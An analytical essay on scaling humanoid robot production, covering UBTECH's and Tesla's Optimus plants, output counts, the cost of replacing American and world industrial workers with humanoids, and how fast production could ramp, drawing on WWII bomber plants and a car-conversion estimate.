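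Instead of a fixed assembly line, UBTECH uses rotating workbenches, small robot arms and driverless carts so that it can build different models side by side. This layout suits a company that expects its designs to change. UBTECH first tested it in a digital copy of the workshop made with Siemens software. The company's own humanoids also work in the plant alongside people, unstacking, stacking, loading and carrying. Gasgoo describes the plant as robots making robots for this reason, but doesn't mention the humanoids doing any of the fine assembly.

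### Floor space and staff for ten million a year

Denain and Rivière's estimate of 0.09 robots per square foot assumes that RoboFab reaches 60% of its target, but the plant's actual output is 13–40 times lower than that. UBTECH's plan works out at a similar 0.07 robots per square foot. This supports the estimate as a density that companies plan for, but neither company has yet shown that density in operation.

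Denain and Rivière compare the 110 million square feet (ten million square metres) needed to make ten million humanoids a year to 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. The space needed depends heavily on working hours. If UBTECH's line can keep its pace for 6,000 hours a year, the same output needs about 42 million square feet, or roughly eight such factories. A builder in a hurry would run long hours before adding floor space, so 110 million square feet is probably too high for an all-out effort.

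The staffing estimate looks too low. It assumes 2,000 construction workers for each of the 20 factories, or 40,000 in all. For operations, it assumes 40,000 people if staffing resembles a battery plant's and 80,000–120,000 if it resembles a car plant's. Most of the jobs need no advanced skills, so the companies could train people during construction.

With 40,000–120,000 staff, each worker would produce 83–250 humanoids a year, compared with a planned 20 at RoboFab, 59 cars at Hyundai's Georgia plant and 128 at Xiaomi's. Applying RoboFab's staff per square foot to the full 110 million square feet gives nearly 800,000 people. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that extrapolating from RoboFab gives a higher number than theirs, and attribute the difference to its small scale. Large plants will need fewer people per robot than RoboFab, but a staff of 40,000 would have to make about twice as many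 units per worker as Xiaomi's does, and a humanoid has many more small joints than a car. A few hundred thousand workers seems a safer estimate for the first plants on this scale.

That is still a small workforce by industrial standards. Foxconn alone employed around a million people when it tried to automate phone assembly. Hiring that many workers would be difficult in one city, but not across a country with China's manufacturing workforce.

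### Tesla's targets and its output

Tesla has by far the largest plans. In its April 2026 update, it described the million-a-year line at Fremont and a second line in Texas with a long-term capacity of ten million. It listed both as under construction, a label that covers everything from putting up the building to installing tools.

Tesla's targets for Optimus have slipped repeatedly. In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would build 10,000 of the robots that year, according to the news site Electrek, and a year later he admitted that none were doing useful work. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reports a plan from October 2025 to have a one-million-unit production line by the end of 2026. When Tesla was preparing to convert the Fremont line, its target was only to start production, and Musk told investors that the production rate was impossible to predict.

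Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X in early May 2026 and began replacing their production lines. On an earnings call during this work, Musk said that Optimus had no existing supply chain, so Tesla had to create one or make the parts itself (AllMind transcript). He expected output to follow an S-curve, with an unusually long, flat start because so many parts were new.

Tesla increased production of its Optimus robot from a few dozen a week in the second quarter to several hundred a week in August, according to a report by the technology publication The Information, summarised in Lambert (2026), *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*. Managers wanted an automated line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, and eventually the planned 20,000.

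If Tesla maintained its August rate of several hundred robots a week for the rest of 2026, it would make very roughly 10,000 that year, the number Musk promised for 2025. The August rate is about 2% of Fremont's planned capacity, and even 1,000 a week would be only 5%.

These robots are unfinished. Lambert describes fragile hands, parts that don't line up on the assembly line and suppliers that can't maintain quality at volume. Tesla uses most of the robots for testing, training and collecting data. The few that work in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Tesla plans to sell a different version instead. That version still has to pass stricter durability and reliability tests, and changes to the hands could make some of the current tooling useless.

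In its 21 October update, Tesla reported that production had begun on high-volume lines at Fremont. *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Tesla called this stage "Early Ramp" and gave no production target. Hale (2026) points out in *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* that the update shows only a dash for Optimus capacity. In April, Tesla listed capacities for other lines in early ramp, such as 7 gigawatt-hours of battery cells a year in Nevada, and noted that those figures included expected capacity. Tesla may therefore be less sure of Fremont's capacity than the design figure of one million suggests.

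Musk has told investors that customer shipments could begin in 2027 (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). In early December 2026 he repeated that he expected large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*). He didn't say how many robots that meant. An output of 20,000 a week is therefore about a year away at the earliest, and will probably take longer given Tesla's record with these targets.

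The plan for Fremont also assumes very high output per unit of floor space. The Model S and X lines could make 90,000 cars a year. If the robot line uses about the same space, Tesla plans to make 11 robots for every car it could make there. Denain and Rivière's figures for output per unit of floor space are nearly equal for robots and cars, which implies around 80,000 robots a year in the same space. Running day and night might triple or quadruple that. To make up the rest, Tesla would need faster, more automated assembly than any humanoid maker has yet shown.

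The Texas plan is more ambitious, at ten million robots a year. Zhou (2026), in *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up*, reports that construction of a separate building north of the existing factory began at the end of March. By September, drone footage showed most of the main steel frame in place and crews pouring concrete on several floors. If the new building is as large as the existing Texas factory, it would need 20 times Denain and Rivière's density to meet the target. The pace of construction supports the earlier finding that buildings go up fast, but it gives little indication of when the machines inside will make robots at the planned rate.

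### Tesla's spending in 2026

Tesla's capital spending has risen sharply, though by less than it planned. It spent $8.5 billion in 2025. In October 2026, it cut its forecast for the year from more than $25 billion to more than $20 billion, according to *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B* (Lambert, 2026). It had spent $2.5 billion in the first quarter. *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026, Tencent News) puts third-quarter spending at $4.7 billion, when analysts had expected about $7.5 billion. To reach $20 billion for the year, spending in the second and fourth quarters would need to total nearly $13 billion.

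Tesla doesn't report how much of its forecast $20 billion budget is for Optimus. The budget also pays for AI computing, solar power, battery materials, chip manufacturing and new vehicle lines, so dividing it by a million robots wouldn't give the factory cost per robot. At the Chinese assembly-line cost of $1,200–1,600 per robot, a line for a million robots would cost $1.2–1.6 billion, less than a tenth of Tesla's forecast. American prices would raise that. Factories to make joints and hands in-house would add another $6–12 billion, at $6,000–12,000 per robot.

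At $28,000 per robot, the figure from scaling Hyundai's plant by floor space, a Fremont line making a million robots a year would cost $28 billion, more than Tesla originally forecast spending across the whole company. Tesla clearly isn't planning on that basis. But the cost of making a million robots a year can't be inferred from Tesla's spending so far, because the automated line that managers wanted by the end of 2026 would provide only about 5% of that capacity.

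### What the output counts include

Chinese output has probably grown several-fold in a year. Gan Xiaobin, an official at China's industry ministry, said in July that the country would make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's output of humanoid robot to exceed 100,000 this year* (2026). That is at least five times most estimates of world output in 2025, but only about 1% of companies' announced capacity, or about 8% excluding Tesla's Texas plant. The shortage of precision reducers would keep output far below the announced capacity anyway.

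The count of 100,000 may include many small robots. UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, as many as Denain and Rivière estimate the world made in 2025. Only 921 of UBTECH's robots, or 6%, were full-size.

Those 921 robots brought in 590 million yuan, or about $94,000 each, out of total revenue of 1.27 billion yuan. Even if UBTECH sold nothing else, the other 15,202 humanoids can't have averaged more than about 45,000 yuan ($6,600) each. Small humanoids use smaller motors and gears, so making thousands of them doesn't show that a company could make as many full-size ones.

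Differences in counting probably explain part of the apparent boom. UBTECH's reported growth of 268% implies that it sold around 4,400 humanoids in the first half of 2025, about a third of the 13,317 that Omdia counted worldwide for the whole year. Omdia and others most likely left out many of the smallest robots, while UBTECH included them. If Gan's 100,000 uses a definition as broad as UBTECH's, comparing it with the 2025 estimates exaggerates the growth.

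Sales of full-size robots are growing even faster, but from a tiny base. UBTECH's sales rose about twentyfold, from around 45 robots in the first half of 2025 to around 900 in the first half of 2026. That is a rate of about 1,800 a year, so the Liuzhou plant opened with more than five times the capacity UBTECH needed.

A rough estimate of full-size humanoid output in 2026 is therefore a little over 20,000 robots, far below 100,000. It assumes that 12% of Chinese output is full-size, twice UBTECH's share, which gives 12,000 robots, and then adds Tesla's output. The 12% is a guess, and companies that specialise in factory robots could push it higher.

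Few of these robots replace a worker. Denain and Rivière found that most buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids for research or marketing, and Tesla still uses most of its own for testing. UBTECH's industrial robots do something closer to ordinary work, but moving boxes at Liuzhou is only a small part of the work at the plant. Until humanoids can do more factory jobs, new assembly plants will mainly add unused capacity.

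## How many robots an industrial supply chain needs, and the total bill

Replacing the physical workforce of American manufacturing, mining and freight with humanoids would cost about $580 billion up front on mid-range assumptions. Other defensible assumptions give totals from $85 billion to $5.7 trillion. The largest cause of that spread is the replacement ratio, the number of full-time workers one robot replaces. All these estimates assume that humanoids can do the jobs, which today's robots mostly can't.

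### Working out the replacement ratio

The ratio comes from three numbers:

replacement ratio = (robot's working hours per year × its speed relative to a person) ÷ a person's working hours per year

Speed here means good output per hour, so dropped or misplaced parts lower it. If a person works 2,000 hours a year and a robot works all 8,760 at human speed, the robot does the work of 4.4 people, close to Binder's figure of four.

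Robots stop to charge, cool down and undergo repairs. *This time, we are the horses*, an optimistic forecast by Seba, Dorr and Libby for the think tank RethinkX, estimates that they will work perhaps 7,000 hours a year, or 80% of the time.

| Robot's hours a year | What limits them | Ratio at human speed | At half speed | At quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,760 | Nothing | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
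| 7,000 | A fifth of the year lost to stops | 3.5 | 1.75 | 0.9 |
| 6,000 | Nearly a third lost | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 4,000 | The site runs two shifts | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2,000 | The site runs one shift | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The last two rows matter because a robot's ability to work long hours is no advantage in a factory that closes at five o'clock. To get a ratio above two, the owner usually has to run the whole site at night as well.

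Short battery life matters less if a robot can change its own battery. McKinsey calls uptime the main barrier to wider use, because one charge covers only part of a shift of 8 to 12 hours. *UBTech Walker S2 Swaps Batteries Autonomously* (Price, 2025) reports that UBTECH's Walker S2 can change its own battery in under three minutes. If it does that every two hours, it loses about 2% of its time, compared with 25% for a robot that has to plug in for an hour after every three hours of work.

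We also have to subtract human help from the ratio of workers replaced per robot. If one attendant looks after five robots that each work 6,000 hours a year, each robot needs 1,200 hours of attendance a year, or 0.6 of a full-time job. A half-speed robot with a ratio of 1.5 before this subtraction therefore saves only 0.9 of a worker.

### What robots have managed at work

The best-documented factory job for a humanoid robot is at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the company's second-generation humanoid placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture, where ordinary robot arms welded them. It had to place parts to within 5 millimetres in two seconds. Over 11 months, the robots worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

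Each cycle used three parts, so those totals imply about 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds of running time. BMW's line required one every 84 seconds, so the robots' average output was only 56% of the required rate. Some of the shortfall may be time the robots spent waiting for the line, so they could have been fast enough while working.

Assembly Magazine (2025) counts two robots, which makes 625 hours each. Figure describes six months of daily running, so each robot ran at a rate of about 1,250 hours a year, which gives a ratio of 0.6 even at full human speed. The shift pattern explains much of the low ratio, since the station ran for only about 2,600 hours a year.

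Figure set targets of more than 99% correct placement and no human interventions in a shift, but it did not publish results for either. The forearm failed more often than any other part, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model. That model is now at the same plant, sorting parts into the order the line uses them and pulling a heavy cart. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) calls this a first demonstration and gives no hours or speeds.

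Figure has also shown its robots working around the clock, though only at its own headquarters. In a 2026 livestream, they turned packages so that the labels faced the right way. They sorted more than 28,000 in the first 24 hours, or one every 3.1 seconds, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. The company reported zero failures, but an outside expert cited in Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* observed that some barcodes faced the wrong way and that a robot knocked a package off the belt.

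TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight* describes three robots taking shifts at one post in the livestream, while TechRepublic counts four. The robots not working were presumably charging. Staffing one post around the clock all year takes 4.4 full-time people, so if the robots matched a person's pace, each would replace 1.1–1.5 workers.

UBTECH's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, said in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was 30–50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). A person also had to change the robot's hand when it switched tasks. At that productivity, a robot working 6,000–7,000 hours a year would do the work of 0.9–1.75 people. UBTECH is aiming for 80% of human productivity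 by 2027, which would raise this to 2.4–2.8 people.

Early gains can be quick. In an article carried by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), a UBTECH vice president said the handling efficiency of the company's robots had doubled since they entered a car factory for training in October 2024. Doubling is easier from a very low starting point than from 50%.

Agility's Digit has the longest record in warehouses. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) covers a site in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, where Digit lifts plastic boxes from small mobile robots onto conveyors. GXO and Agility signed their commercial agreement in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), so 100,000 boxes by November 2025 is about 200 a day. A person moving one box every 20 seconds would move 200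 in a little over an hour. The low rate probably reflects how little GXO used the robots rather than how fast they can move, but Agility gives no speed, uptime or intervention figures to settle it.

Agility's Digit robots have reportedly logged 65,000 hours across all their sites, about what nine robots would log in a year at 7,000 hours each. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) found three robots at Agility's flagship customer and company revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026. It also quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, the founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoids installed in 2025 are working.

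If trials succeed, GXO plans to use up to 1,000 robots from Apptronik, another American company, over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

The most impressive speed comes from a very narrow job. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily Online, 2026) reports that a robot called the G2 cut screw threads into aluminium seat-belt parts at a Chinese factory in as little as 12.9 seconds. A worker takes about 18 seconds, so the robot was about 1.4 times as fast at its best. Its maker says the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error in a separate trial.

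Cloth is much harder. The same article reports that robots from Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, successfully separate pieces of one type of fabric 97% of the time. A reporter at a trade fair watched one take ten seconds per piece, and at that speed it would fail every five or six minutes. Aitu's chief executive put the robots at 20–30% of human efficiency in *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026), which the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 republished from the Chinese news outlet Tide News. At 25% efficiency and 6,000 hours, the ratio is 0.75. Aitu still expects its robot to pay for itself in about 18 months.

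Today's evidence therefore supports a ratio of about one, give or take a half, for a few simple tasks. Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the robots, and the figures seldom include the human help the robots receive. Ratios of four or six are for robots that nobody has yet put to work.

### Counting the workers behind a product

The count of jobs the robots must fill has to include workers throughout the supply chain, not only those in the final factory. A car plant buys seats from a company that buys steel from a mill. The mill buys ore from a mine, and the mine buys trucks.

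Input-output tables deal with this loop. Each industry's purchases from every other, per dollar of its own output, go into a grid called A. If d is the list of finished goods that customers want, the total output x that all the industries must produce is:

x = d + Ad + A²d + A³d + … = (I − A)⁻¹d

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. The term Ad is what the direct suppliers make, A²d is what their suppliers make, and so on. The terms shrink because every industry adds some value of its own. Multiplying each industry's output by its jobs per dollar of output and adding the results gives the labour in the whole chain.

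In an invented example with two industries, carmakers spend 80 cents of each dollar of sales on parts and materials, and the parts and materials industry spends 50 cents of each dollar of sales on its own products. An order for $1 million of cars then requires $800,000 of parts and materials, which require another $400,000, then $200,000, and so on, for a total of $1.6 million. If carmakers employ 0.5 people per $1 million of output and the parts and materials industry employs 2.8, the order supports half a job at the carmaker and about 4.5 jobs in the parts and materials industry.

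The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment requirements tables, which show how many jobs in each industry are needed to support final sales. In the motor vehicles column, each row gives the jobs in one industry that $1 million of final motor vehicle sales supports. The rows include trucking, steel and electricity.

A shortcut gives roughly the sum of that column. The price of a car equals the total value companies add along the chain, and in 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion with about 12.8 million employees, or around $203,000 per employee. So making $1 million of cars a year should take about five people. Hyundai's Georgia plant, with 8,500 planned jobs and 500,000 cars a year, would employ only half a person per $1 million if its cars left the factory at $35,000 each. On these figures, about nine-tenths of the work of making a car happens outside the car plant.

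The shortcut probably gives too few workers, because many parts come from countries where each worker adds less value. If half the value came from places where workers add a third as much, the headcount would double. Ordinary input-output tables also treat new machines and buildings as final purchases, so they leave the people who make replacements for worn-out presses out of the car's supply chain. With $2.10 of capital per dollar of value added, and perhaps 7% of it wearing out each year, counting these workers would add about 15% to the headcount.

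The count also adds up fractions of jobs. If a copper mine sells 1% of its metal to this chain, the table counts 1% of its miners as part of the chain. A standalone chain would need at least a small mine of its own.

### The bill for one job

The three cases below use the same low, middle and high costs for each worker replaced. One robot replaces 3.5 workers if it works at human speed for 7,000 hours a year, 1.5 at half speed for 6,000 hours, and 0.5 at quarter speed for two shifts. The middle ratio matches the best that current robots achieve, because a humanoid able to replace a whole workforce would presumably be better than today's.

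Robots last three years in all three versions. At 6,000–7,000 hours a year, that is close to the 20,000-hour working life that Seba and colleagues use as an illustration. The new plants can make a third of the fleet each year, so they finish it after three years, just as the first robots wear out. The same plants then make the replacements, which avoids paying for a second set.

| Cost | Low | Middle | High |
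|---|---|---|---|
| Making one robot, without plant costs | $19,300 | $48,000 | $91,500 |
| Its share of new plants | $2,300 | $6,700 | $28,300 |
| Installing it | $2,000 | $12,500 | $100,000 |
| **Total per robot** | $23,600 | $67,200 | $219,800 |
| Replacement ratio | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Robots and plants, per job | $6,700 | $44,800 | $439,600 |
| Computing, per job | $330 | $3,300 | $33,000 |
| **Total per job** | $7,100 | $48,100 | $472,600 |

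The estimates start from production costs of $20,000, $50,000 and $100,000 per robot, roughly matching Tesla's target, a robot with Bank of America's 2025 parts cost, and a Western-built robot today. McKinsey gives a higher range of $150,000–500,000 for prototypes, and Nexithon Technologies reports that one customer has ordered 1,000 of Agility's robots for $300 million, but those prices are too high for staffing an industry.

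The low, middle and high estimates of plant cost are $7,000, $20,000 and $85,000 per robot of yearly capacity. The low and middle estimates cover final assembly and the factories that make joints and hands. The high estimate covers every layer of suppliers behind a $35,000 parts bill, using the average for American manufacturing and assuming no supplier has spare capacity. Dividing each estimate by three gives the plant cost per robot in the fleet.

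Production costs already include wear on those plants. To avoid counting that wear twice, the first row deducts a tenth of the plant cost, or $2,000 in the middle version, from the cost of each robot.

The installation costs used here are guesses, set at 10%, 25% and 100% of the robot's production cost. They cover chargers, spare batteries, safety equipment and the time spent teaching the robot the job. For a fixed robot arm, the rest of the cell costs about twice as much as the arm. A humanoid should need less because the workplace already suits a human body, but according to McKinsey, the humanoid Digit still has to work in partly separated areas of Amazon's warehouses for safety reasons.

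The middle computing figure comes from Binder's server price, with a tenfold range either way. It belongs to the job, not the robot, because two slow robots doing one person's work need about as much thinking between them as one fast one. (This is a simplification. Slow robots still have to watch where they're going.)

### Three cases

The first case is a carmaker that sells 500,000 cars a year at $35,000 each. Its annual sales of $17.5 billion support about 87,500 jobs through the supply chain. Around 70% of American manufacturing employees are production workers, so about 61,000 of those jobs are physical. The rest are desk jobs, which AI could do without a robot body.

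For the second case, official counts show that a little under 13 million people work in American manufacturing, 0.6 million in mining and logging, and about 3.5 million in trucking, rail and water transport, and warehousing. The total is about 17 million, of whom perhaps 12 million do physical work. Using an input-output table to add supplier jobs would count workers twice, because the total already includes suppliers such as the steelworkers who make steel for car plants.

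The third case covers the whole world. The International Labour Organization estimates that roughly 850 million people work in industry, including construction and utilities. If 80% of them do physical work, robots would have to fill 680 million jobs.

| | Carmaker's supply chain | US manufacturing, mining and freight | World industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical jobs | 61,000 | 12 million | 680 million |
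| Robots, low version | 17,000 | 3.4 million | 194 million |
| Robots, middle | 41,000 | 8 million | 453 million |
| Robots, high | 122,000 | 24 million | 1.4 billion |
| Up-front cost, low | $430 million | $85 billion | $4.8 trillion |
| Up-front cost, middle | $2.9 billion | $577 billion | $33 trillion |
| Up-front cost, high | $29 billion | $5.7 trillion | $321 trillion |
| Replacing worn-out robots, middle | $650 million a year | $128 billion a year | $7.3 trillion a year |

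In the middle estimate for the United States, twelve million jobs at 1.5 jobs per robot require eight million robots, which cost $384 billion to make. The plants must produce 2.67 million robots a year and cost $53 billion, at $20,000 per robot of annual capacity. Installation adds $100 billion and computing $40 billion.

That $577 billion is about a year's pay for the workers the robots replace, at $50,000 each. From the fourth year, making replacement robots costs $128 billion a year, bringing the ten-year total to about $1.5 trillion, more than half of it for replacements. If a robot's hands cost a fifth as much as the robot and last only a year, replacing them would add $53 billion a year.

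Longer working days don't reduce the replacement bill if robots wear out with use. A half-speed robot that lasts 20,000 hours does five worker-years of work, whether those hours are spread over three years or ten. In the high version, replacements alone cost $61,000 a year per job, which is more than the worker's assumed pay, so an ordinary company would keep its workers.

Robots would also have to make the replacement robots. At five jobs per $1 million, $128 billion of yearly production needs about 640,000 workers, around 450,000 of them in physical jobs. This adds less than 4% to the 12 million, so the middle result barely changes. The same calculation adds about a fifth in the high version.

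The carmaker's $2.9 billion bill is well under half of what Hyundai paid for its car plant in Georgia. But that figure covers staffing existing mines and mills only in proportion to what the carmaker buys from them, and a carmaker can't buy 0.02 of a robot miner for each of its suppliers' suppliers.

The world figures need more caution. The high one is nearly three times the world's yearly economic output, so nobody could do this under its assumptions. The middle one is probably too high as well, because it replaces jobs one for one. The United States makes about a sixth of the world's manufactured goods by value with around 3% of the workers, because those workers have more machinery. Matching world output this way would take six times the American case, or about $3.5 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world total in the table. That figure leaves out construction and the large amount of ordinary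 machinery a builder would also have to buy.

### What moves the total most

Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, gives these results for each job replaced:

| Input changed | Low to high value | Total per job |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement ratio | 3.5 to 0.5 | $22,500–137,700 |
| Installation | $2,000 to $100,000 per robot | $41,100–106,400 |
| Cost of making a robot | $19,300 to $91,500 | $29,000–77,100 |
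| Computing | $330 to $33,000 per job | $45,100–77,800 |
| New plants | $7,000 to $85,000 per robot of yearly capacity | $45,200–62,500 |

The replacement ratio affects the total most, changing it sixfold. Doubling a robot's speed would save customers more than halving its price, because each robot also adds installation and plant costs.

The factories matter least, raising the middle total by less than a third even with every layer of suppliers included. Finishing the fleet in one year instead of three would require plants three times as large, adding about $9,000 per job.

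Computing could cost more than everything else if the estimates of brain performance are badly wrong. At the high end of Binder's range, it would cost around $330,000 per job.

### If fixed machines did half the work

About 1.5 million of the 17 million American jobs are in trucking, where self-driving vehicles would make more sense than humanoids. The fixed robot cell in the earlier example costs $22,500 for each job it replaces, less than half the middle figure for a humanoid.

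If such cells took over half of the 12 million physical jobs, the middle American total would fall from $577 billion to about $420 billion, still well inside the same range. The actual saving may be smaller, because American factories have already automated many of the jobs that suit fixed machines. At BMW, robot arms were already doing the welding, and the humanoid's task was to feed them. People often still do the remaining jobs because a fixed machine would cost too much or fail too often. In the low version, with humanoids at $7,100 per job, the cells would cost more than the humanoids.

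### Repair, construction and things that go wrong

The number of robots has to be calculated separately for each type of job, because using an average ratio underestimates the total. Suppose a fifth of the 12 million jobs involve repairs, construction work and handling unexpected problems, and each robot can do only 0.25 of these jobs, compared with 1.5 of the others. The harder jobs then need 9.6 million robots and the easier ones 6.4 million. This doubles the fleet to 16 million and raises the up-front cost to about $1.1 trillion. Averaging the two ratios in proportion to the jobs would give 1.25 jobs per robot and a fleet of only 9.6 million.

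Ratios are probably low in this kind of work, partly because a repair robot spends much of its time waiting. If a remote pumping station needs 500 hours of attention a year, a robot stationed there replaces a quarter of a worker even if it works as fast as a human. The work also varies more. In 羊城晚报, Tan Dapeng, a mechanical engineer at Zhejiang University of Technology, gives the example of turning a nut. The threads have to line up first, and if the nut is slightly out of specification, an experienced mechanic adjusts the angle by hand. According to the same article, veteran workers in a chemical plant can tell from a machine's vibration or noise that something is wrong.

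Robots also lose time while they learn such things. When a Tide News reporter visited the carmaker Zeekr's factory, the humanoids were away because engineers had sent them back to the laboratory for retuning.

A ratio of 0.25 could still be too pessimistic for a mature fleet. Like human crews, repair robots could travel between sites, using self-driving vans, and once one robot had learned to free a seized bearing, every robot with the same hands could copy the skill. But the ratio is zero for any job that robots can't do at all, so a supply chain with even a few thousand such jobs would still need people to do them.

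## How quickly robot output could rise in factories run by people

Meeting the middle estimate for American manufacturing, mining and freight would take plants that make about 2.7 million humanoids a year. The world made around 16,000 in 2025. Two published estimates of how fast output could grow differ by about a hundredfold. Todd thinks a billion a year might be possible within five years. Denain and Rivière, in a report for the research group Epoch AI, think 5–10 million a year is plausible three years after a surge in demand. Both figures exclude any help from robots and advanced AI. Past surges in production support a figure close to the lower estimate.

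### Why a new line starts slowly

When one station on a production line stops, the rest soon have to wait. Suppose a robot line has 50 stations with no storage between them. If each station works 95% of the time, all 50 are working at once only 8% of the time. At 98% per station the line runs 36% of the time, and at 99.5% it runs 78%. Fixing one station adds little output while the others keep stopping, but much more once the others run well. This is one reason output stays flat for months and then climbs steeply.

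A robot's yield, the share of units that pass inspection without repair or scrapping, depends on every joint being good. If 95% of joints are good, only 21% of robots with 30 joints have no bad ones. At 99%, the figure is 74%. Testing each joint before assembly avoids much of this loss, but some faults show up only when the whole robot moves.

A shortage of any one part also limits output. A factory that receives hands for 600 robots and everything else for 1,000 can finish only 600. AgiBot, a Shanghai company that had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, described these problems in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). It called building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up suppliers and quality control "entirely separate challenges".

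### Four bomber plants

The American bomber programme of the Second World War is a well-documented case of increasing production of a complex product. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces, covers four new assembly plants at Omaha, Tulsa, Kansas City and Fort Worth. The companies and the government signed the construction contracts in February and March 1941. In December 1942, about 21 months later, all four plants were running at 20% of capacity or less. They reached full operation in late 1943, more than two and a half years after the contracts.

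*The Production Record*, the next chapter of the same history, describes what held such plants back. The Omaha plant was supposed to have all its machine tools by January 1942 but had only half. Elsewhere, engines and airframes were late because parts makers were waiting for machine tools. Aluminium was scarce, especially the forgings and sheet used in aircraft. Managers were scarce too, because the five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees to over 100,000 in five years. So many workers left that in 1942 aircraft makers had to hire 2,100 people for every 1,000 they added.

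Once the plants were running, they improved quickly.

| Aircraft and maker | Labour per airframe, January 1943 | January 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| B-17 bomber, Boeing | 35,400 hours | 18,600 hours |
| B-24 bomber, Consolidated Vultee | 24,800 hours | 14,500 hours |
| P-47 fighter, Republic | 22,200 hours | 9,100 hours |
| C-46 transport, Curtiss | 113,000 hours | 49,500 hours |

Between 1940 and 1944 the industry's floor space grew perhaps twelvefold and its workforce sixteenfold, while its output by weight grew 45-fold, so output per square foot almost quadrupled. A mature humanoid plant could plausibly improve as much, which is another reason to think that the 110 million square feet Denain and Rivière allow for ten million robots a year is too high.

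Two other problems from wartime aircraft production would probably recur with robots. First, manufacturers wanted the military to freeze its designs, but its needs kept changing in combat. Factories therefore mass-produced a standard model, and separate modification centres, eventually 28 of them, altered the finished aircraft. Second, the Air Corps had ordered too few spare parts, and by the summer of 1941 it was using about a fifth of its new planes for parts. A robot maker under pressure to report finished robots could likewise produce too few spare hands, even though hands wear out quickly.

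### Todd's billion robots a year

In January 2025 Todd estimated how many robots the world's car industry could make if it switched products:

- 90 million cars a year × 1,500 kg each = 135 billion kg
- 135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot = 1.7 billion robots
- 1.7 billion robots × 50% conversion efficiency = about 840 million robots a year

He rounds this to a billion and suggests that the industry could reach that number in under five years. He means this as an order-of-magnitude estimate and says that getting there could take much longer.

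Todd's argument starts from demand. He assumes that robots will be able to do the physical work billions of people now do, and will eventually cost under $1 an hour to run. He expects demand to reach a billion robots a year quickly, and in an online discussion of the estimate he added that early profit margins of 90–99% would give companies a huge incentive to expand. If the robots are clumsy, he expects demand to be lower. One reader objected that 10,000 robots a year may be the wrong starting point if none of them is good enough to count.

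Demand on this scale is possible but would reshape the economy. Buying a billion robots a year at $10,000 each would cost $10 trillion, or 8–9% of world output. In 1944, in the middle of a total war, the United States spent 7–8% of its output on aircraft.

Todd's estimate also assumes that the car plants would be available to convert. Another reader objected that people would still want cars, and more so as cars became scarce. Todd replied that converting half the plants would still give half a billion robots, which is a fair answer for an estimate this rough. But the plants' owners would also have to want to convert. In 1940 and 1941, American aircraft companies struggled to find subcontractors because many suitable firms preferred to supply the car industry until civilian car production was cut back.

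### Whether car tonnage can become robots

Counting by weight is the weakest part of the estimate. Readers pointed out that a humanoid has far more motors and joints than a car and needs more machine time per kilogram. Todd accepted that he should have allowed a factor of two for this. The allowance should probably be much larger, since a robot's parts cost over ten times as much per kilogram as a car.

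An estimate based on floor space is much lower. At 0.1 cars a year per square foot, making 90 million cars a year takes about 900 million square feet. At Denain and Rivière's 0.09 robots a year per square foot, the same space would yield 81 million robots a year, about a twentieth of the 1.7 billion Todd gets before his efficiency adjustment. Running three shifts at the pace UBTECH gives for its Liuzhou line would raise output to around 220 million.

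Todd's method would also have overestimated wartime aircraft production. American factories made about 4.5 million cars and trucks in 1940, at roughly 1,400 kg each. At 50% efficiency, the method would have predicted over 3 billion kg of aircraft a year. Actual production peaked in 1944 at about 500 million kg of airframes, and aircraft companies built much of that. The comparison is a little harsh, because the airframe figure leaves out engines and carmakers were also making tanks, trucks and guns, but the prediction is still several times too high.

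Nobody has measured the 50% conversion efficiency, and Todd asked readers who knew about manufacturing to help him improve the estimate. Ford stripped its Louisville plant to an empty shell when converting it, which suggests that a converted factory keeps mostly its building, power supply and workforce.

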